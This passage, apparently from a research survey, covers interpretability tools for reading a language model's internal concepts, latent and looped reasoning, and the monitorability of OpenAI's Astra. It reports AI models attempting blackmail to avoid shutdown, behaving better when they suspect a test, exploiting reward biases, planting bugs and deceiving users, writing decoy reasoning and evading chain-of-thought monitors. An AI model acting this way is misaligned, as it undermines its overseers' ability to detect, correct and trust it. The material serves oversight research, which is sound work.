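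The model is worse at suppressing a concept than at thinking about one when told to. An instruction to ignore a concept made it appear less often than an instruction to think about it, but more often than no instruction at all. In another test, when researchers told the model not to think about each of 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the training that turned the model into an assistant. They tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to suppress the concept. They did not show that the failure produced the word, and the instruction alone might have.

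Much of what the model knows affects its output without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model also breaks lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When a question required the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear there, and changing those in the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same edit did not move the line breaks.

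For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the edit would not simply block the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. The edit barely affected performance on general-knowledge multiple choice, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

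Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the argument for chains of thought, since the model doesn't have to hold a result in its activations once it has written it down.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that Claude can still do without the J-space "automatic" and those it can't flexible. The distinction is plausible for continuing a Spanish passage, but it is partly circular, because they also suggest defining an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. They cannot yet predict which group a new task will fall into, and they don't know what mechanism brings a concept into the J-space.

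### What the lens found in safety tests

In a staged test that sometimes leads models to attempt blackmail, the model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also listed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs.

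The result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. This was not the only reason, since the edited model still refused in 93% of runs. Nanda thinks part of the effect may arise simply because the edit stopped the model from writing words such as "test", which may then have changed its reasoning. Nanda still expects some real effect, but considers the lens more useful for generating explanations than for confirming them.

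The method did well at suggesting a hidden goal in a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" showed up in the model's activations at the start of its responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those of an ordinary version of the model. The logit lens found neither word. Deliberate training on a narrow goal may leave unusually strong traces, though, so goals that arise by accident could be harder to spot.

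A reading that shows nothing suspicious also does not guarantee safety. If the model can break lines without using the J-space, a thoroughly practised form of misbehaviour might not need it either. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several.

### Training on questions nobody will ask

If a model reasons silently with things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training, which works as follows:

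1. Start Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 10,000 tasks and stop each one partway through. In some, the model has already done something wrong.
2. Add a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Have the model write a thoughtful answer while it can see 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and train the model to give the same answer without them. Only the words of the answer count towards the loss.

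The training never shows the model a corrected version of the task, and the later tests omit the reflection question. In one test, an agent has failed to find a software bug, planted one instead, and must now report its progress. The other test consists of 100 role-plays in which the model has hidden instructions to deceive the user, for instance by overstating legal risks to earn higher fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

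After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space. The researchers then removed the directions for 176 such words in the first test and 63 in the second:

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

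In the planted-bug test, removing the words reversed most of the improvement. In the other test, removing them made both models worse. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but its lead over the original model shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of the training's benefit therefore seems to have survived, either through words missing from the list or through changes that the lens doesn't detect.

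The method is an attractive way to control a model because nobody has to demonstrate the right action in every situation. But it is much less precise than adding a rule to Soar, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether it can instil anything more specific than a habit of considering ethical principles. Nanda adds that several other theories of how language models work could have suggested the method, so its success is weak evidence for the J-space in particular.

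### Descriptions in whole sentences

The Jacobian lens can list only single tokens, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation in a few paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description alone.

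Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding:

loss = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error by the reconstructor. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

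This loss does not require readable English, so the pair could have developed a private code. In some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. As a check, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

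Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions helped to explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

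In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that result, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a very similar case and found the words "hiding" and "secret". They attribute "hiding" to the instructions, which described the tool calls as private, so the word may not indicate deception.

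The autoencoder also revealed unspoken suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. It flagged 4% of real coding sessions. These rates are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested in more transcripts than this method flagged, probably because 50 positions can easily miss a short passage.

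In an audit of the bias-exploiting model, AI agents with an autoencoder could identify the cause of its behaviour without seeing its training data. But an autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual biases without connecting them to the scoring system.

### How a fluent description can be wrong

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilt activations improved.

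The training objective helps explain this, because a false detail can still help the reconstructor if it points to the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims on a related subject harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. The training therefore favours descriptions that have the right associations, even if they name the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty.

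A verbalizer's claims about the text are easy to check, but a claim that the model "believes" it is being tested can't be checked directly. A verbalizer that produces false quotations might also produce false claims about beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions, and confirm important findings by another method.

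Editing a description is one such test. For the carrot poem, the researchers edited the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. The poem then ended with the new rhyme about half the time, though some endings were garbled.

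A second edit is more convincing because it did not mention the desired output. The model had been told that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave one even though the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations made odd numbers much more common. Such edits are as easy to write as edits to a chain of thought, but they are less reliable because an imperfect reconstructor must first turn the text back into activations.

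### Whether these states are symbols

The "France" direction designates France in Newell and Simon's sense, since questions about the capital, the language and the continent can all draw on it. A symbol system also needs to copy its symbols. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that are especially good at carrying J-space content from one position to another. When they disabled the top 1% of these heads, the model could name a concept planted in its activations only 9% of the time, down from 54%. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), some parts of the network have about a hundred times as many components connected to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones.

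Symbols are also discrete, whereas activations vary continuously. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The network can therefore turn a graded input into something close to a choice between two symbols, as the umbrella unit does with its threshold.

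The lens hasn't revealed how the model might combine these concepts. "Pour the small jug into the large one" and "pour the large jug into the small one" could both produce the list "pour, small, large, jug". Soar's linked triples and Spaun's bound vectors distinguish the two instructions. A capable language model must also distinguish them, perhaps in activations outside the J-space or through the order of the words, but a list of active concepts doesn't show how. The evidence so far supports the existence of reusable, word-like states, but it doesn't yet show that the model builds them into the larger expressions that Newell and Simon required.

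The link with words may also come partly from the tool, since the lens can only find directions that match tokens. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, philosophers and researchers who study AI consciousness, suggest that the model's own concepts may be different. The model might have a concept for "sheepdog", which may not be a single token, or separate concepts for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. Those separate dog concepts would supply some of the missing structure.

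### The workspace analogy

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find close parallels in the J-space. They point to its limited contents, the use of those contents in many different tasks and the separation between deliberate and automatic processing. They also note that activity in the J-space is "spiky", with a few words strongly active and most near zero, as one would expect from a continuous system imitating discrete symbols.

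They also see important differences. Activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself through loops, while a standard transformer passes information through its layers once per token. The theory also predicts specialised neurons, which the J-space lacks. The J-space's 25 active words seem like a lot compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, though the gap is probably smaller because many of the words are variations on one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any moment across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

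The theory has helped suggest experiments, including one on deliberate control, which is classically tested by asking someone to resist an obvious response. Anthropic adapted this test by giving Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, then asking it to name a different country. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. The model apparently needs the concept in those layers to avoid naming France.

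Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. This claim is enough for someone who wants to read or edit a model's reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used. Butlin and colleagues see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the system matches the theory in full, including separate specialised modules, which Gurnee and colleagues do not claim. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison altogether.

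### Repeating the experiments on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so independent tests have to use other models. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using a version of the spider prompt. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the result from reading activations, but not the results from editing them.

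Nanda and two junior researchers went further in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Swapping concepts only weakly affected which item the model named, and holding a concept on instruction worked moderately well. Experiments on translation and spelling mistakes also succeeded. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the result did not show two separate steps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the replication had errors. Nanda still finds the evidence for a working memory of intermediate results compelling, but is less sure that the memory's detailed properties will hold in other models.

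The lens takes little enough computing power for many groups to try. Nanda's team used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that ten work almost as well. Building a rough version for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight high-end graphics chips. After that, each reading needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer before the usual scoring step. An autoencoder, by comparison, needs two more language models and a long training run.

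The replication also found something new, because Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and untitled lines of verse, the lens listed phrases meaning "what does this mean?" shortly before words such as "poem". Pushing the activations away from these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun, although removing the phrases had little effect. The finding is preliminary, but if it holds up, the phrases mark a step in the model's processing as well as a concept. An English-language model may take the same step without having a single token for it, in which case the lens would not show it.

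## Looped and latent-reasoning models: thinking without text

Claude can work out "spider" without writing it, but its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take in its activations. To take more, an ordinary transformer has to write a token and start again from the first layer. Some newer models can instead pass activations directly from one round of computation to the next, which researchers call latent reasoning. This lets them take many more dependent steps without producing text.

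### How little a token carries

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, and most tokens carry much less, because a predictable word gives the next pass little new information. A token that the model gave a probability of one half carries one bit. A vector of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 131,072 bits, as much as about 7,900 tokens could carry at most.

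That ratio overstates how much information a model loses by writing. Much of the vector's capacity probably holds noise or repetition, and attention still gives later passes access to earlier vectors. The bottleneck matters most when no option is clearly the most likely. If a model solving a maze gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%, it has to write one of them, whereas a vector could carry both options and their probabilities into the next round.

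Text is a narrow channel, but it is readable and can also remove small errors. Each time the model writes a token, it rounds its state to one of a fixed set of symbols, much as Spaun's clean-up step replaces a noisy vector with an exact digit. Small errors may build up if the model instead reuses a vector many times.

### Feeding the vector back

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model uses its final vector to pick a token, then looks up that token's input vector for the next pass. Coconut skips both steps and uses the final vector as the next input. After a set number of these latent steps, it resumes generating tokens.

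Nobody can write example latent vectors for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues trained Coconut in stages. They started with problems that had written solutions and replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the second, and so on. Only the remaining text counted towards the loss. Gradients passed back through the latent vectors, so the model learned to produce vectors that helped it predict that text.

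The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The numbers in brackets show how many tokens or latent steps the model generated on average.

| Test | Answer only | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 16.5% | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) |
| Logic with many false trails (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) |

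Coconut did best on ProsQA, where the model must find a path through a network of statements such as "every A is a B". Hao and colleagues argued that its vectors could represent several possible next steps at once. In one example, they gave the model a maths problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When they converted the first latent vector into tokens, the most likely ones included "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3). Either calculation is a sensible first step, but a written solution would have had to pick one.

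On school mathematics, however, Coconut remained well behind written reasoning. Without the staged training it scored 14.4%, worse than the model that answered immediately. Training was also slow, because each latent step needs the output of the previous one and the passes have to run in sequence. When the steps are text, the whole solution is known in advance, so the network can train on every position at once.

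### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats some of its layers before it emits each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. On every loop, the block receives its previous output along with the original input. With 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, using the weights of only eight.

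During training, Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops around an average of 32, so a user can choose the number when running the model, or stop once another loop hardly changes the prediction. To save memory, they sent gradients back through only the last eight loops. They also tracked the activations from loop to loop. Some settled at a fixed point, while those for certain tokens, including numbers in arithmetic problems, followed circular paths.

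The model solved almost none of the GSM8k problems with one loop and about 28% with 32. But it could also write out its working, so the loops supported written reasoning more than they replaced it. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that extra loops brought only marginal gains on arithmetic and fell well short of writing out the steps.

Later looped models have made better use of their parameters. In October 2025 a team led by ByteDance researchers released Ouro. Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. Controlled experiments suggested that Ouro was better at combining facts but did not store more of them. This makes sense because repeating a layer adds computation but no new weights for storing facts.

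Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Running a layer twice takes about as much arithmetic as running two different layers once, so looping alone can't explain that saving. Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but it saves computation only if the model can run fewer layers in total, train for fewer steps or write fewer tokens to reach the same result.

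Raschka points out that reusing layers, as looped models do, adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and does not stop the model from writing a chain of thought. Kahn's description of the final answer as the only readable output is therefore not true of looped models in general.

### Measuring depth that nobody can read

Coconut and looped transformers both lengthen the chain of computation that a model can complete between readable outputs. In 2026 Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed measuring this length as opaque serial depth. They represent the system as a graph of small operations and find the longest path that doesn't pass through an interpretable bottleneck, such as a written token. If this path is short, the model has to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task that needs many dependent steps.

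Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version in September 2026, mainly to settle what counts as a bottleneck. Its conditions are roughly these:

- The model must have started out by learning to imitate human material at that point, such as text, code or images.
- It can emit only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning.
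- Nobody may have rebuilt the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.
- Training must not send gradients back through the tokens as though they were continuous numbers.

Coconut's vectors don't meet these conditions. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions are in English, but they don't meet the conditions either, because training optimises them to encode activations. The conditions do allow ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the text hard to follow.

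For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the number of entries in each vector, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because each operation takes only two inputs. Adding 8,192 numbers in pairs takes 13 rounds, and combining information from 131,072 positions takes 17. A 60-layer model with those dimensions therefore has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

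| Version of the model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One pass | 5,160 |
| A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens | 5,160 |
| Maximum text length doubled | 5,220 |
| All 60 layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 100 latent steps in a row | 516,000 |

Writing 10,000 tokens adds a lot of computation but no opaque depth, because each token is a bottleneck. According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The version with two loops is within that range, and about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. But depth in open models has grown so slowly that even a doubling would match years of ordinary scaling. The version with 100 latent steps has a depth 30 times the 17,000 figure.

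The main advantage of this number is that developers can calculate it before training begins. But it measures how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, not whether a trained model does any. It also counts tokens as readable even when the chain of thought is garbled. Redwood acknowledges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores too high, because the model contains long chains of operations that do very little. The measure also wouldn't detect deeply recurrent models switching from text to activations to communicate with one another, a change that would worry Redwood.

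### The report about GPT-6 Astra

The week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the method to that of Geiping and colleagues. It also quoted a source with knowledge of Astra's development, who expected such models to reveal less of their thinking. The report added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself.

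Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could copy the method and use far more loops.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces his reply. Outsiders can't turn this into a number, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. If GPT-4 was as deep as the 60-layer example, the upper limit for Astra would be 10,320, equivalent to running every layer twice. That would be far from a model that reasons entirely in activations. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad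 if true", welcomed the clarification.

The relief was only partial because, whatever the cause, Astra's written reasoning had become less informative. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What Astra can do without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra mathematics problems and required immediate answers. It summarised the results as a time horizon, which is how long people need to solve problems that a model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that contamination may have inflated the estimate, since Astra could have recalled the answers to any problems it had seen in training.

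*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* uses a wider set of 37 benchmarks and reaches a similar figure, but it relies on a strong assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few difficult tasks to show the limit of its ability. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of between 2 and 96 hours, with an assumed score of zero on each, reduces this to about 19 minutes. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One commenter objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the invented zeros. GPT-5.5's horizon on the original version of the test was 3 minutes.

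The scores on individual tasks are more informative than the average:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra improved greatly on some tasks and only slightly on others. Sudoku often requires trying a digit, following its consequences and backing up, so it should be hard for a model with a limited number of steps. The chess result is a reason not to read too much into this, though, because strong players can solve many tactical puzzles by recognising a pattern.

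The same post also reports that ending the prompt with filler, the numbers from 1 to 500, raised Astra's guessing-adjusted score in competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. Astra benefited without any training by the testers, whereas Pfau and colleagues' small transformers needed special training to benefit from rows of dots. Since filler adds no serial depth, looping is not the only way for a model to do more computation without writing.

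### How much its text reveals

OpenAI compared the two models on its usual monitorability tests. For most reasoning lengths, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol, as did one that also saw the model's actions. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged information that had influenced them.

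Most of the decline came from short chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several environments but did not close in two others, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. There Astra wrote what looked like an independent argument for its answer, so a reader could not detect the influence.

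Astra's control over its own reasoning had also grown. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about how to reason 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. In its own test, the AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and again found that control weakened as the reasoning got longer. When asked to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly, so the text it wrote had almost nothing to do with the computation behind its answer.

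When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it sometimes went undetected, though monitors that also saw its actions were generally much harder to evade. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra therefore still leaves evidence on tasks it can't do without writing out its reasoning at length, but the range of such tasks is shrinking.

The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but the reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases.

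### General capability, architecture or training data

OpenAI attributes the rise in controllability mainly to greater intelligence. In the system card, it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain the rise, and fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. It also found that controllability rises with the ability to answer without written reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI alignment researcher, also attributed the wider drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

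The correlation could also appear if looping were part of the cause, because extra loops should help a model answer without writing. Raschka replies that a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. That is a good argument against treating loops as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed to Astra.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for general progress to explain. It estimates that the earlier trend would have given Astra a time horizon of five to nine minutes, not thirty. Contamination could account for part of that difference. The post also notes that OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, whereas Astra's controllability rose during such training. It suggests other possible causes, including indirect pressure on the chain of thought and training data full of discussions about how companies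 monitor their models. Redwood considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

Pachocki's essay of September 6 adds a cause largely unrelated to depth or intelligence. Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.

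OpenAI's November 10 study, which linked rising controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated text, also examined how much models can do without a chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the base model, meaning better text prediction, improved this ability, as did some changes in architecture.

The study therefore supports parts of each explanation. It confirms OpenAI's argument that better base models need to write less, but makes architecture harder to dismiss as an explanation. Its finding on training data gives the critics some support, although text written by models is not the same as text about monitoring. The study does not show how much of the drop in Astra is due to architecture. The best way to find out would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare them at the same level of overall ability.

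If loops caused most of the decline, developers could address it by giving them up and accepting a less efficient model. If general capability caused it, banning loops would help only a little, which is why *Astra is hard to monitor* treats OpenAI's explanation as the worse news.

Further training may restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage with a reward for informative reasoning, like the one Anwar and colleagues had proposed. This stage improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less readable, in one case through training that compressed it. Because the models were degraded on purpose, the result doesn't show that the method would work on a model like Astra.

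### Reading and steering latent steps

A study from August 2026 found that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model writes its reasoning down. Astra's results fit the finding about task structure, since its monitorability held up in some environments and fell sharply in others. The importance of internal access gives developers an advantage over outside auditors, who often see only text and sometimes only a summary of it. In the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks.

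Looped models make it harder to read activations with lenses and autoencoders. Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Geiping's model as it did arithmetic. They found little evidence of a readable chain of steps, and what they could read depended heavily on which layer in the loop they examined and how they decoded it. The model can apparently hold information in a different form at each stage of the loop, even though it reuses the same weights.

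Users can adjust the amount of latent reasoning fairly easily. In Geiping's model, they can raise or lower the number of loops without retraining. Like the effort setting on a reasoning model, this changes how long the model reasons but doesn't determine the content of its reasoning.

Evidence that the content of latent reasoning can be steered is much weaker. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues disturbed both Coconut's latent vectors and the tokens of written chains of thought. Disturbing the written tokens changed the model's answers far more. They also found that Coconut exploited biases in the test data, and concluded that its latent steps act more like placeholders than reasoning.

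This casts doubt on the idea that Coconut's vectors hold a set of branches under consideration, at least on the tests that Zhang and colleagues used. Decoding "180" from a vector shows that the number is present, but not that the answer depends on it. The insensitivity also makes control harder. Even when a vector can be decoded, correcting a mistaken step requires an edit that changes the conclusion, as replacing "spider" with "ant" did in Claude.

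### What developers could disclose

The dispute over Astra took place mostly on social media, among people who didn't know how many loops the model used. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues had recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was a co-author.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) turns that general advice into three requests:

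1. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, or something equivalent, and an outside party would verify it.
2. They would share their evidence on monitorability and let outside experts run further tests, for instance every six months.
3. They would publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that one is safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

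The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included because an architecture is easier to abandon early in development. An outside evaluator could verify the reports by interviewing employees, so the company would not have to hand over its design. Employees would also have a confidential way to report false claims. A company could express its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would have avoided the difficulty with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4.

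Instead of measuring depth, Redwood suggests tracking how much a new method improves performance without written reasoning relative to performance overall. This would detect any method that disproportionately helps hidden reasoning, whatever its architecture. It would also address Raschka's point, because it applies the same test to a larger ordinary model and a looped one. But it depends on good benchmarks, and many existing ones are already too easy for Astra.

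Redwood accepts that its proposal would require companies to reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this. The investigation into how OpenAI's models came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 supports that argument, because investigators relied heavily on chains of thought to reconstruct what happened. They would have had far less evidence if the models had reasoned in activations instead of text.

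OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI did not explain how it would define that limit.

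## Machine-checked proof: a network proposes and a program verifies

An overseer who can't follow how a model reached an answer can sometimes check the answer instead. Mathematics allows the strictest checks. Lean checks every step of a proof, as it did for LeanPlan's heuristics, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or an uninterpretable network wrote the proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check its solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

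### Statements as types

Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers or lists of names. A type checker rejects a program that supplies a name where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a statement in Lean is a type and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean only has to check that the object has the right type.

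People seldom write these objects by hand. They use tactics, small programs that build the object step by step while Lean displays the goals that remain. Take the statement that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". For example, if it is raining and Anna is going out, then Anna is going out and it is raining. In Lean's notation, ∧ means "and":

| Tactic | Known facts | Remaining goals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | for all P and Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
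| `intro P Q h` | h is a proof of P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | h, as before | Q; P |
| `exact h.2` | h, as before | P |
| `exact h.1` | h, as before | none |

The tactics have built the object `fun P Q h ↦ ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, a function that takes a proof `h` of "P and Q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. The kernel, the small program at Lean's core, then checks this object from scratch. `h.2` proves Q and `h.1` proves P, so the pair has the type "Q and P". If the halves were in their original order, the first would prove P where the type requires a proof of Q, and the kernel would reject the object.

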